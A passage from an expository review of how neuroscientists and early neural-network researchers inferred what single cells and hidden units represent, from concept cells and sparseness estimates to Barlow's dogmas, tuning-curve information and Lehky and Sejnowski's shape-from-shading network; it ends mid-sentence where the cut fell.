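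Each experiment had two sessions. The screening session used about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers then analysed the recordings to see which pictures had produced a response. In the testing session, held within a few hours, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response, in different poses, clothes and sizes. A typical testing session used about 89 pictures covering 14 people or things. The patient saw each picture six times, for one second, and pressed a key to say whether it showed a face. In 18 of the 21 testing sessions the researchers also showed written names.

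They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small clusters of cells whose spikes they could not separate. A signal counted as responding to a picture if it contained at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and the response exceeded the average level beforehand by five standard deviations. By this test, 132 signals responded to at least one picture.

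The researchers called a signal *invariant* if it responded to different pictures of the same thing. To test for this, they measured how well its firing separated all the pictures of, say, one actress from all the other pictures. The score is the area under an ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the actress produces more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of anything else, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A signal passed if its score was higher than the scores of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 51 signals that passed, 38 responded to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a kind of food.

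A cell in one patient's hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own, with a score of 1.00, and was almost silent for the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and her written name, but not to pictures of other Catwomen. A face and a row of letters share no shape or colour, so a visual feature of the kind Tanaka studied cannot explain this. Eight of the 132 signals responded to a person and to that person's name but to no other name. One signal responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient thought both buildings were the Opera House. This is a single case from a small cluster of cells, but it suggests that the response depended on what the patient thought the picture showed.

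This is better evidence than a list of top pictures because the researchers chose the label in the morning and tested it later on different pictures. They used many varied pictures of the person who drew the strongest response, but compared that person with only a dozen or so other people and things, plus some single pictures. So the study gives strong evidence that some cells respond to many forms of one thing, but much weaker evidence that they respond only to that thing.

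Quian Quiroga and colleagues made the same point. Eight of the 51 invariant signals responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. They also argued that finding a cell's only picture within half an hour would be very lucky. If a cell responded to just one of 10,000 things, a random set of 90 would include that thing less than 1% of the time. But 13% of the signals responded to at least one picture, although many of those signals combined several cells and the researchers had chosen pictures that the patients were likely to know.

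### How many other things would the cell respond to?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate. They called the fraction of all stimuli that a cell responds to its *sparseness*, a. For a grandmother cell in a person who knows U things, a is 1/U. If an experimenter shows S unrelated pictures, the probability that the cell responds to exactly s of them is

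P(s) = C(S, s) · a^s · (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S.

Suppose a cell responds to 100 of the 20,000 things a person can recognise, so that a is 0.5%. In a set of 88 unrelated pictures, it has a 64% chance of responding to none, a 28% chance of responding to exactly one, and a 7% chance of responding to two or more. If the experimenter sets aside the cells that respond to none, four out of five of the remaining cells like this one will respond to exactly one picture. They will look like grandmother cells, even though each responds to 99 other things. With 2,000 pictures, fewer than one such cell in a thousand would respond to only one or none.

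Waydo and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from the observed responses back to a. They treated every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on each session, including the cells that had not responded to anything. The data came from 1,425 signals in 34 sessions with 11 patients. The average estimate was 0.54% with the five-standard-deviation rule for a response and 1.2% with a looser rule of three. They concluded that a most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, a sparseness of 0.54% means each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them. It also means a typical picture activates about five million of the region's roughly one billion cells.

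This estimate is far below the figure from the 2005 study, in which the average responsive signal reacted to 2.8% of the pictures. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* gives a range similar to the 2005 figure, 1–3%. The 2005 average includes only signals that responded to at least one picture, so with 89 pictures it could hardly fall below 1.1%. The testing sets also contained several pictures of each person, and a cell that responded to all seven pictures of one actress was counted as responding to seven pictures.

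The estimate of 50 to 150 things is rough. Waydo and colleagues assumed that all the cells have the same sparseness, but their own check casts doubt on this. At a sparseness of 0.54%, a typical session should have produced about 16 responding signals, which together reacted to 18 pictures. The real sessions averaged about 8 responding signals and 16 pictures, as would happen if some cells respond to many things and others to none. When the researchers left out half of the silent signals, the estimate rose to 0.9%, or between 90 and 270 things per cell. Other biases make the estimate too high. Many cells near an electrode never fire during a session and so go unrecorded, and the patients saw pictures chosen to be familiar to them. Waydo and colleagues therefore treated their figure as an upper bound. They also allowed that the cells might be signalling that something is familiar or recent,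 in which case each might respond to only a few of the hundreds of things the patient was keeping track of.

These estimates don't identify the other things a cell responds to. A label like "Jennifer Aniston cell" would be badly wrong if those things were unrelated to her, but only slightly too narrow if they were all actors in the same television series. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed 25 patients 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories, while recording 4,917 signals. A program trained to identify the category from the cells' combined activity could also do so for new pictures. Similar things therefore produce similar patterns across many cells, which suggests that the other things a cell responds to are not a random assortment. However, a result about a whole population does not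 establish what any one cell responds to.

### Searching beyond the collection

A set of pictures can show that a cell responds more to a hand than to a pear, and varied pictures of hands can show which differences between hands the cell ignores. But the set may leave out the best stimulus, as Hubel and Wiesel's spots did. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, write that researchers have traditionally found effective stimuli through "a combination of intuition, insights from previous studies, and luck". The waved hand and the coloured slides are examples of this.

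To find out how much a limited set of pictures misses, Xiao and Kreiman used units in image networks as stand-ins for cells, because a unit's responses, unlike a cell's, can be measured for every image in a huge dataset. They recorded how strongly units in an ImageNet classifier responded to all 1,431,167 images. The strongest response in a random sample was usually well below the strongest in the full set. Larger samples did better, but each doubling of the sample added about the same small amount. For units near the output, images from only ten categories gave worse results than images drawn from the whole dataset, which is discouraging for physiologists, who often use a handful of categories.

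Their alternative, XDream, makes new images and uses the responses to improve them. A generator network turns lists of numbers into pictures. The program shows 20 pictures to the cell or unit, keeps and recombines the lists that produced the strongest responses, and repeats this 500 times. It needs only the responses, so it can be used on a living brain. An earlier study had used it to find strong stimuli for cells in two areas of the macaque visual cortex, including the inferotemporal cortex. For an output unit that had learned to recognise goldfish, the best of 10,000 random pictures, as many as XDream uses, gave an activation of 30.67. The best in the whole dataset gave 40.55, and XDream's image gave 72.42.

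The program's results don't depend on someone's choice of pictures, but people still have to interpret them. It looks only for strong responses, so it doesn't show what a cell responds to least. When Xiao and Kreiman ran it from ten random starting points, the final activations were about the same, but the images differed in detail. When they blended two of these images, the halfway version usually activated units in the later layers less than either original. They suggested that a unit's strong images may form separate groups, or one group with a complicated shape. If the groups are separate, a single optimised image shows only one of them.

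## The theory that a strong response signals a feature

The search methods, from the waved hand to XDream, all end with a stimulus that makes a cell fire hard. Physiologists usually went further and said that the cell *signals* that stimulus. To say that a cell signals hands is to say that a hand can be inferred from its firing rate, whereas the search only shows how fast the cell fires when a hand is presented. Other brain cells have to work from the firing rate because they receive only spikes.

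A strong response may not signal a cell's preferred stimulus, even when that stimulus has been identified correctly. Suppose a cell fires about 50 spikes per second to every face and about 45 to one in a hundred pictures without faces, and that one picture in a thousand shows a face. Any ranking by average response puts faces at the top. But if a later cell treats every rate above 30 as a strong response, only about one strong response in eleven comes from a face, and the other ten come from pictures that don't appear at the top of the ranking.

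Barlow, who had called some frog cells fly detectors in 1953, made the step from strong response to feature explicit over the next two decades. Barlow (1961) set out three hypotheses about sensory relays, the stations where nerve cells pass signals on towards the brain. The simplest was that they detect "passwords", patterns with a special significance for the animal. A password is either right or wrong, so this hypothesis gives no reason for a cell to fire at one rate rather than another.

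### Firing rate as a degree of certainty

Barlow wrote in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that responding to a particular pattern was the easy part of recognition, and that the hard part was avoiding accidental responses to stimuli that share some of the pattern's features. His work with Levick on the rabbit's retina suggested a mechanism, in which a cell fires if at least one input in one group is active and no input in a second group vetoes it. Barlow expressed this as a logical formula, but pointed out that the formula was flawed because logical variables have only two values, while cells fire at many different rates.

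Barlow used the example of someone walking towards a swing door in a dark house, who must decide whether to put out a hand. The decision depends on how likely the door is to be closed at that hour and how bad each mistake would be, since walking into a closed door is worse than reaching out when the door is open. The eyes add information about how probable the light reaching them would be if the door were closed, and how probable it would be if the door were open. Barlow suggested that a sensory cell's firing rate expresses something of this kind, "the degree of certainty that the trigger feature is present". The trigger feature is the pattern the cell is supposed to signal.

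He built the measure of certainty the way a statistician tests a hypothesis:

1. Choose the trigger feature. For an "on" cell it is an increase in light.
2. Take its negation as the null hypothesis: the light has not increased.
3. Calculate the probability p of what the receptors registered, assuming the null hypothesis is true.
4. Let the cell's output be −log p, so that an event that would be very unlikely without the feature gives a large output.

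Barlow calculated the outputs of an ideal cell that counts light quanta, the smallest units of light. Quanta arrive at random, so the count varies even in steady light, with a variance equal to its average (a Poisson distribution). The cell's output is the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability that steady light would produce a count at least as high as the one observed. If the cell has adapted to an average of 10 quanta, it will count 12 or more about 30% of the time in steady light, so a count of 12 gives an output of 0.5. If the average is 100, a count of 120 or more has a probability of about 2.8%, and the output is 1.6. At an average of 1,000, the probability of 1,200 or more is about 5 in 10 billion, and the output is 9.3. A count 20% above the average is therefore much better evidence that the light has changed when the light is bright. Independent probabilities multiply and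 their logarithms add, so a later cell could combine evidence from several inputs by summing them. Barlow admitted that the choice of function was arbitrary.

Barlow then compared the ideal cell with recordings that he and Levick had made from an "on" and an "off" cell in the cat. They let each cell adapt to a steady light, changed the brightness at the centre of its field for 1.28 seconds and counted the extra spikes. As in the calculation, the curves were steeper in brighter light, but unlike the ideal outputs, they levelled off at about 100 spikes per second. This is modest support, because it comes from only two cells and other accounts of how cells adapt to light would also predict steeper curves. Barlow wrote only that graded responses "may" signal certainty.

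The method is also hard to extend beyond simple features, because it requires knowing how likely a given response is when the feature is absent. This probability can be calculated for an increase in light, since "the light has not increased" is a precise statement. But "this is not a hand" covers every other picture, and nobody knows how often those pictures would produce the response.

### The five dogmas

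Barlow's best-known statement of the theory is a 1972 paper, *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* He put forward five propositions that he called dogmas, though he also called them speculative. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces them. In paraphrase:

1. To understand the nervous system, study the interactions between cells, and not anything larger or smaller.
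2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active cells as possible.
3. Experience and development match the trigger features of cells to patterns that recur in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level cells out of very many. Each corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as the events a word stands for.
5. A high firing rate in these cells corresponds to high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

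Together, the last two dogmas come close to the assumption behind labelling a unit by its strongest inputs. If a cell's feature is about as complex as the meaning of a word, a person can hope to name it, and if a high firing rate means certainty that the feature is present, the strongest responses are where to look for the name. The dogma about economy also supports attending to strong responses, because a strong response from a cell that fires strongly for one input in a hundred excludes 99% of the possibilities.

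*Horace Barlow*, an obituary by Sejnowski (2021), explains that Barlow proposed "cardinal cells", each representing a combination of features, with a group of them needed to represent an object. He argued against "pontifical cells", each of which would stand for a unique object. A word for one cardinal cell would therefore name a component of what the animal sees.

David Marr, a theorist of vision, rejected the 1972 paper's claim that describing single cells and their influence on each other is enough to understand the nervous system. In the epilogue to his book *Vision*, which The Information Philosopher quotes, he agreed with one idea behind the claim, that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing. But he argued that the claim leaves out the computational theory, an account of what the cells' activity is for. On that view, a correct list of every cell's trigger feature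 would still be an incomplete explanation.

### When the inference holds

Bayes' rule shows what the step from "fires most to F" to "signals F" needs. The odds that feature F is present, once a cell has fired at rate r, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

L(r) = P(r | F present) / P(r | F absent)

In the example of the face cell, a strong response is about 100 times as likely with a face as without one. The odds beforehand are 1 to 999, so a strong response raises them to about 1 to 10. For a high rate to signal F, three things have to be true:

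- The rate rises as the evidence for F grows.
- Other features do not raise the rate, or do so too rarely to matter.
- The cells that receive the spikes treat a higher rate as stronger evidence for F.

In Barlow and Levick's cats, the firing rate levelled off above about 100 spikes per second, so good evidence and overwhelming evidence produced similar rates. Hartline's "off" fibres in the frog depart further from the theory, since their bursts shrank under the brightest lights.

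Interference from other features is a more serious problem, and Barlow's paper contains an example. Levick recorded a rabbit cell while a spot of light moved across its field in one direction and then back. The cell preferred the same direction whatever the brightness of the background, and in a second series it did so whether the spot was a hundred times as bright as the background or a fifth as bright. That is strong evidence for the label "movement in this direction". But the cell responded more strongly when the background was brighter, so its firing rate depended on the light as well as the movement. Barlow could have answered that his ideal detector also gives a larger output in brighter light, where the evidence for any change is better.

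That answer does not work for smell. Barwich, Firestein and Dietrich (2025), in *Wider Than the Sky*, describe odour receptors as selective for features without being specific to any one of them. A receptor may respond to the polar surface area of one odour molecule, a chemical group in another, and the size of a ring of atoms in a third. A strong response therefore makes all three features more likely but does not show which is present. Barlow proposed vetoing inputs to remove unwanted responses, which could work in principle, but there has to be a veto for each confusing stimulus.

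Recordings from a single cell cannot establish how other cells use its spikes. *Neural Coding*, a report by Donald Perkel and Theodore Bullock on a 1968 meeting, lists firing rate as one of several candidate codes, along with the identity of the active fibre, the variability of the intervals between spikes, and their pattern in time. If later cells depended on the timing of spikes, two stimuli that produced the same number of spikes could mean different things. Barwich and colleagues raise a similar question about brain maps in general when they ask who is reading them.

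### The slopes of the tuning curve

A cell's response distinguishes neighbouring stimuli best on the slopes of its tuning curve, not at its preferred stimulus. The simple formula for Fisher information, f′(θ)², applies when the noise is the same at every firing rate. Real cells are noisier when they fire faster, which moves the point of best discrimination further from the peak.

Take a cell that prefers vertical edges and fires at an average of 50 spikes per second when it sees one. Its tuning curve is a Gaussian bell with a width (standard deviation) of 20 degrees, so for an edge tilted by θ degrees

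f(θ) = 50 · exp(−θ² / 800)

If the spike count follows a Poisson distribution and the experimenter records for T seconds, the Fisher information is

J(θ) = T · f′(θ)² / f(θ)

The formula divides by f because the noise variance equals the average count. J is useful because of a theorem that no unbiased estimate of the angle from the spike count can have a standard error smaller than 1/√J. With the curve above and T = 1, J(θ) = 50 · θ² · exp(−θ²/800) / 160,000. J is smallest at θ = 0, where it is zero, and largest at θ = 20√2, or about 28 degrees.

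| Tilt from vertical | Average spikes in one second | Best possible standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50.0 | No finite value |
| 10° | 44.1 | 6.0° |
| 20° | 30.3 | 3.6° |
| 28.3° | 18.4 | 3.3° |
| 40° | 6.8 | 3.8° |
| 60° | 0.6 | 8.9° |

The cell is most precise when it fires at about 37% of its maximum rate. It is more precise at 40 degrees, where it produces about seven spikes, than at 10 degrees, where it produces 44.

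Fisher information concerns small differences, though, and a neuron with zero Fisher information at its peak can still distinguish larger differences there. An edge tilted by 20 degrees produces about 20 fewer spikes than a vertical one. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 9, so one second of firing separates the edges fairly well. An edge tilted by 60 degrees produces almost no spikes, so it is very unlikely to be confused with a vertical one.

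Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, found a way to weigh these two abilities against each other. For each response r, they calculated how much it reduces uncertainty about the stimulus:

i(r) = H(Θ) − H(Θ | r)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the stimulus in bits, calculated before and after the response is seen. Each stimulus's score is the average of i(r) over the responses it produces, weighted by how often it produces them. A stimulus scores well if it tends to produce responses that few other stimuli produce.

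For a bell-shaped tuning curve with little noise, the best-scoring stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, close to where the curve is steepest. With four times as much noise, the best score moved to the peak itself. Noise makes medium firing rates ambiguous, because they can come from weaker stimuli that happened to produce extra spikes or from stronger ones that produced too few. Very high rates have fewer possible causes, so they remain informative.

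Butts and Goldman also used published measurements from real cells. They assumed that cells in the primary visual cortex have Poisson noise. A cell there with the average firing rate scored best at the peak. A cell that fired three times as much scored best near the slopes, though the peak scored nearly as well. A cricket's wind-sensing cell, at its measured noise level, scored best 67 degrees from its preferred wind direction. Tripling the noise moved the best score to the peak.

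So physiologists can defend identifying a cell with its preferred stimulus, at least for cells as noisy as the average in that sample, when the question is roughly whether something like that stimulus is present. This defence does not extend to fine comparisons, and the animal's task determines which kind of question matters. Butts and Goldman made this point about two experiments on a movement-sensitive area of the monkey's brain, where the choice of task determined whether the peak or the slope mattered.

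### One cell among many

A single cell's rate can also be ambiguous however long the cell is recorded. The cell in the example fires about 25 spikes per second both to an edge tilted 23.5 degrees to the right and to a vertical edge so faint that it halves the response. A second cell with the same curve, centred on 40 degrees to the right, fires about 36 spikes per second to the tilted edge and only about 3 to the faint vertical one. The two rates together identify the stimulus, though neither does alone. In population coding, the meaning of a cell's rate depends on what other cells are doing.

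In the cricket, wind direction can be read exactly from a population of cells. Butts and Goldman describe four wind-sensitive cells whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each has a tuning curve close to a cosine, cut off at zero. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the wind comes from 30, the cell at 0 fires at 87% of its maximum, the cell at 90 fires at 50%, and the others are silent. If each cell is drawn as an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length proportional to its firing rate, the sum of the arrows points to exactly 30 degrees. Using only the most active cell's preferred direction would give 0 degrees, an error of 30.

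Preferred stimuli are therefore still useful in population coding, because they supply the directions of the arrows, but a cell's high rate is no longer treated as a message by itself.

Mollon's textbook chapter *Neural Analysis* (1977) explains visual after-effects, which give some indirect evidence about how the human brain reads such populations. After looking at tilted stripes for half a minute, people see vertical stripes as tilted the other way. The standard explanation assumes that many cells with overlapping preferences respond to any stripe, and that later stages of visual processing estimate its angle from where in this population the activity peaks. Long viewing tires the cells that responded most, so the next stripe produces a peak shifted away from them.

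The explanation predicts that a test pattern identical to the one that tired the cells will weaken the peak without moving it, so the distortion should be greatest for patterns that differ somewhat from that one. Colin Blakemore and Peter Sutton had measured the distortion for the fineness of stripes and found it greatest for stripes about 1.4 to 2 times as fine or as coarse as those people had adapted to. Apparent contrast, however, fell most for stripes of the same fineness, as one would expect if firing rate carried contrast directly. The strength of the response may thus signal contrast, while the position of the most active cells signals fineness. Mollon cautioned that such experiments apply only to the stage of processing at which the adaptation happens.

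A single cell's contribution is a matter of degree. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* quotes the view that "as in any good democracy, individual neurons count for little", and reports that small groups of cells in the rat's touch cortex were seven times better than single cells at identifying which whisker someone had moved. However, *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites experiments in which rodents could detect the electrical stimulation of one cell in the same region. These experiments show that one cell's spikes can affect behaviour, but they don't show that the animal felt a touch on a particular whisker, as a strict reading of the cell's label would predict.

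### Averaging the stimuli before each spike

Physiologists also have a method that never looks for a best stimulus. In reverse correlation, the experimenter shows a rapid random sequence, such as a flickering grid of light and dark squares, and records when the cell fires. The analysis works backwards from the spikes. If the cell fired N spikes at times t₁ to t_N, and s(t) is the list of brightness values on the screen at time t, measured from the average grey, then

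A(τ) = (1/N) · Σ s(tₙ − τ)

The sum runs over all the spikes, and τ is a delay of, for example, 50 milliseconds. Squares that tend to be light before a spike come out light in the average, and squares that make no difference come out grey. Every spike counts equally, and pictures followed by one spike contribute too, not only those followed by five.

The average has a clear meaning only if the cell adds up its inputs. Lindeberg (2013), in *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, gives the definition of a linear operation T on images:

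T(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂) = a₁T(f₁) + a₂T(f₂)

In words, the response to a mixture of two pictures is the same mixture of the responses to each. For a cell with some baseline rate r₀, this means a rate of r₀ + k · s, where k gives the weight of each square and k · s is the sum of the squares' brightness multiplied by their weights. If the brightness values are independent and Gaussian with variance σ², the average stimulus before a spike is (σ²/r₀) · k. It has the same pattern as the weights, so the method recovers the receptive field. (Rates cannot go below zero, so for a real cell this is an approximation that works if the flicker is weak.)

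The condition can be relaxed a little. If the rate is g(k · s) for some smooth function g, the average is still k multiplied by a number proportional to the average slope of g. The average does not recover k when that slope is zero. Suppose g is the square, so that the cell responds equally to a pattern and to its photographic negative. The two precede spikes equally often and cancel out, which leaves a uniform grey, as though the cell had no preference. Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells come close to this, because they respond to a bar almost anywhere in the field. Showing such a cell a bar at the right angle would reveal its preference at once.

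For a linear cell, ranking and averaging identify the same pattern. Among all pictures with the same total contrast, the one that gives the highest k · s has the pattern of k. The strongest stimulus is then enough to predict the response to every other picture, apart from the baseline and an overall scale. This is probably the best justification for describing a cell by its preferred stimulus.

Yet a linear cell is a poor detector. If a picture produces half the response that the cell's preferred pattern does at equal contrast, doubling the picture's contrast will make the two responses equal. Linearity makes the top stimulus a complete description of the cell, but it also lets other features raise the cell's firing rate. Barlow's veto mechanism would make the cell a better detector but also nonlinear, so its strongest stimulus would not predict its other responses. Cells in the temporal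 lobe are far from linear in any case, as Gross's group found when they added bumpy outlines together.

### Responses below the baseline

Barlow's figure of the cat's cells showed only spikes above each cell's steady background firing. He regretted that it left out decreases, such as the drop in an "on" cell's firing when the light goes off. A theory that equates a high rate with certainty doesn't by itself explain what a drop below the background means.

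Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied both the strongest and weakest responses of individual cells. They recorded 453 cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys and 394 in V4, a later visual area, showing between 7,500 and 15,000 different images in each session. They then trained a neural network to predict each cell's responses and used it to rank 1.2 million images, far more than a monkey could view. They kept only the cells for which the network's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the average responses to new images, which left 443 cells in the primary visual cortex and 205 in V4.

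Some cells fitted the traditional picture of a detector and were nearly silent except for a few images. Many others fired steadily without any particular stimulus. Each of these cells fired more in response to one feature and less in response to a different, equally specific one. In between, its response changed roughly in proportion to how much an image resembled one or the other. Karantzas and colleagues gave all the images the same overall contrast within each cell's receptive field to compare patterns rather than brightness, though they acknowledged that this does not remove every effect of contrast.

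For such a cell, a list of the top images describes half of its behaviour. The images at the bottom of the ranking share a pattern of their own instead of merely lacking the one at the top. This fits badly with an extension of the certainty reading in which a drop in firing is evidence against the trigger feature. The rankings come from a model of the cells, and in V4 the model predicted only about half of the cells well enough to use, so the finding is more secure for the primary visual cortex.

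### Which cells and stimuli the theory came from

In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that the evidence for detectors came from a biased sample of the primary visual cortex. Electrodes find cells by their spikes, so physiologists were more likely to record large, active cells than small or quiet ones. The stimuli were also a biased sample, mostly bars, spots and striped patterns that are easy to vary. A description that works for those cells and stimuli could be wrong for much of the area.

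The method makes some of this bias hard to avoid. The review *Information Theory and Cognition* points out that measuring what a neuron transmits about a stimulus only makes sense if the neuron responds to that type of stimulus. Researchers therefore select cells that respond, and a study of selected cells can't show how common such cells are. There may be many quiet cells. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity* reports that firing rates in the touch cortex of rodents are much lower than the classic experiments on the monkey's visual cortex would suggest.

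Low firing rates don't contradict Barlow, though. His dogma about economy says that as few cells as possible should be active at any moment, so most cells should be quiet most of the time, including those whose trigger feature nobody has thought to show. But this lets the theory accommodate almost any silent cell. An experimenter who has found no stimulus that drives a cell cannot tell whether it responds to a rare feature or does something else.

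Selecting stimuli to fit a hypothesis can mislead even a careful observer recording from the right cells. Barlow opened his 1969 paper with an example from his own work. He had read that in a normal frog, each eye makes the animal follow movement in one direction only. To find out whether this began in the retina, he tested whether the ganglion cells of one eye responded only to movement in that direction. They also responded to other directions, so he rejected the idea.

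Some of the cells had seemed to prefer a particular direction, but usually not the one that Barlow's hypothesis required. He used these "funny" results to reject the hypothesis and otherwise paid them little attention. His equipment made it difficult to move a stimulus smoothly in many directions, and he was more interested at the time in how cells pick out weak signals from noise. When Hartline told him that Lettvin's group had reported cells sensitive to direction, Barlow thinks neither he nor Hartline believed much of it at first. He was fully convinced only after he and Hill saw the same thing in rabbits, which they reported in 1963.

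## Hidden units in early neural networks, 1986 to 2012

Physiologists inferred what a cell does from its responses partly because they seldom knew which cells it received signals from or where its spikes went. Anyone who trains an artificial network has a complete record of its connections and the strength of each one, a number called a weight. The first people to study trained networks mostly examined these weights, and ranking inputs by activation came later.

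The networks of the late 1980s typically had one or more layers of *hidden units* between a layer of input units and a layer of output units. The researcher decides what the input and output units stand for, but training determines what the hidden units do. The usual training method, *back-propagation*, compares the network's output with the correct answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error.

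### Reading weights and clustering activations

In 1986 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "mother", the network had to produce the right relative. Each person had their own input unit, so the weights from these units to a hidden unit showed how strongly each person activated it. Hinton could see from the weights that one hidden unit separated the English people from the Italians and that others sorted people by generation or by branch of the family, although he had not supplied any of these categories. His list of weights covered every person the network could receive as input, whereas a display of top images covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

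In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, and analysed its hidden units together rather than one by one. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, they averaged each hidden unit's activation, then grouped the pairings that produced similar patterns across the layer. Vowels and consonants fell into separate groups. The result describes how the layer as a whole organises sounds, but it doesn't give a meaning to any one unit.

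Many researchers thought that the pattern of activity across units was the only sensible level to work at. In a *distributed representation*, a pattern over several units stands for each concept, and each unit helps represent several concepts. The linguist Jeffrey Elman wrote in 1995 that with such representations, typically, "interpretable information cannot be obtained by examining activity of single hidden units". Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, quotes this remark but argues that shared units can still have clear meanings. His example is a 1981 model of reading with separate units for letters and words. Each word needs several letter units and each letter unit serves many words, yet each letter unit clearly stands for its letter. The model's designers had labelled these units themselves, whereas hidden units come without labels. Roy's example therefore shows that a shared unit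 can have a meaning of its own, but not that a trained one will.

### Hidden units as recorded cells

Some researchers with a background in physiology examined hidden units one at a time and compared them with brain cells. David Zipser and Richard Andersen studied how the brain locates an object relative to the head. Because the eyes move, the brain has to combine the object's position on the retina with the direction of gaze.

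*The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes recordings from area 7a, a region towards the back of the monkey's brain. People with damage near there can see but cannot reach accurately for what they see. The experimenters held the monkey's head still and had it look at nine points in turn, flashing a stimulus at the same place on the retina each time. One cell fired strongly when the monkey looked 20 degrees up or to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked 20 degrees down or to the right. Gaze direction changed the response to the flash in all but 16 of the 87 cells tested.

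The background could have caused this, since it also moves across the retina when the eyes move. Andersen and Zipser made many recordings in complete darkness, with only the flash and the point to look at. They also used prisms, which made the monkey turn its eyes without changing where the background fell on the retina, and 11 of 12 cells still changed their responses. The cells' receptive fields had stayed at the same place on the retina, and the direction of gaze only made the response stronger or weaker. Andersen and Zipser therefore modelled the firing rate A as a product:

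A = G(eye position) × W(retinal position)

W is the usual receptive field, and G is a factor that depends on where the eyes point. Suppose G is 1 when the monkey looks left and 0.5 when it looks straight ahead, and that W is 40 spikes per second at the centre of the field. A flash at the centre gives 20 spikes per second when the monkey looks straight ahead. A flash off to one side, where W has fallen to 20, gives the same rate when the monkey looks left, so the firing rate of one cell does not determine where the flash is.

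Zipser and Andersen trained a network with back-propagation to do the same calculation. Its inputs were the position of a stimulus on the retina and the position of the eyes, and its output was the stimulus's position relative to the head. Although nobody had designed the hidden units to multiply the two signals, they developed receptive fields and responses to eye position that closely resembled those of real cells. They could account in some detail for about half the neurons in the area.

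The preferred stimulus would be a poor label for such a cell or unit. Andersen and Zipser describe one cell that responded best to an object 20 degrees below straight ahead, but only while the monkey was looking down. A ranking of all combinations of object and gaze would put that combination first. "Detects objects 20 degrees down" would be a natural name for the cell, but wrong for most directions of gaze.

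### Curved surfaces and edge detectors

The clearest warning from this period against judging a unit only by its strongest responses concerns cells in the visual cortex. Since Hubel and Wiesel, most physiologists had assumed that a cell that responds most strongly to a bar or edge at a certain angle exists to detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Sidney Lehky pointed out that boundaries are rare in images, although most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The same cells also respond, less strongly, to texture and to gradual changes in brightness. Physiologists who cared only about the strongest responses could ignore the weaker ones.

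Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, reported a network that estimated how a surface curves from gradual changes in brightness. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) had already described the model in detail for a short course, in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*. At any point, a surface curves most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it, and the amounts it curves in these two directions are its *principal curvatures*. The network had to estimate both of them, and the direction of the larger one, from a shaded image. Its estimates had to be the same wherever the light came from and wherever the surface lay within the network's field of view.

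The network had three layers:

- The input layer had 122 units, in two overlapping grids of 61. One grid imitated the "on" cells of the retina and the other the "off" cells, with centre-surround receptive fields like those Kuffler had mapped in cats.
- The hidden layer had 27 units.
- The output layer had 24 units, in four rows of six. Each unit in a row preferred a different direction of curvature. Two rows stood for the smaller curvature and two for the larger, with one row of each pair for convex surfaces and the other for concave ones.

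The output units responded to broad, overlapping ranges of directions, so the direction had to be read from the whole row, as with the cricket's wind-sensitive cells. Sejnowski and Lehky trained the network on 2,000 computer-generated images of smooth, matte surfaces. After about 40,000 presentations, the correlation between its outputs and the correct values averaged 0.9. The network also worked on images it had not been trained on.

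Sejnowski and Lehky drew a diagram of all the weights of each hidden unit. The network had only 27 hidden units and about 3,900 connections, so a reader could inspect every weight. On the input side, most of the hidden units had receptive fields much like those of simple cells in the visual cortex. A physiologist who recorded from them with bars of light would have called them bar or edge detectors. But Sejnowski and Lehky had left all sharp boundaries out of the training images so that shading would be the only cue.

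Hidden units with similar input weights could have different output weights. In some units, the output weights varied with the direction of curvature but hardly at all with its sign. In others, they varied with the sign but hardly at all with the direction. One of these units strongly inhibited the output units for convex surfaces, whatever the direction of the curve. A few units had round receptive fields and helped to distinguish the larger curvature from the smaller. The same three types appeared each time Sejnowski and Lehky retrained the network from different random weights, so they were unlikely to be an accident of one run. About 20 hidden units were enough for full performance, and the rest developed no pattern of connections and could be removed without loss.

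Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's connections to the next stage its *projective field*, by analogy with the receptive field. They concluded that it is hard to deduce what a neuron does from its receptive field alone, because its function also depends on where its output goes. The reason is visible in the equation for a hidden unit. If x is the input, w the unit's input weights, b a constant and σ a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, then its activation is

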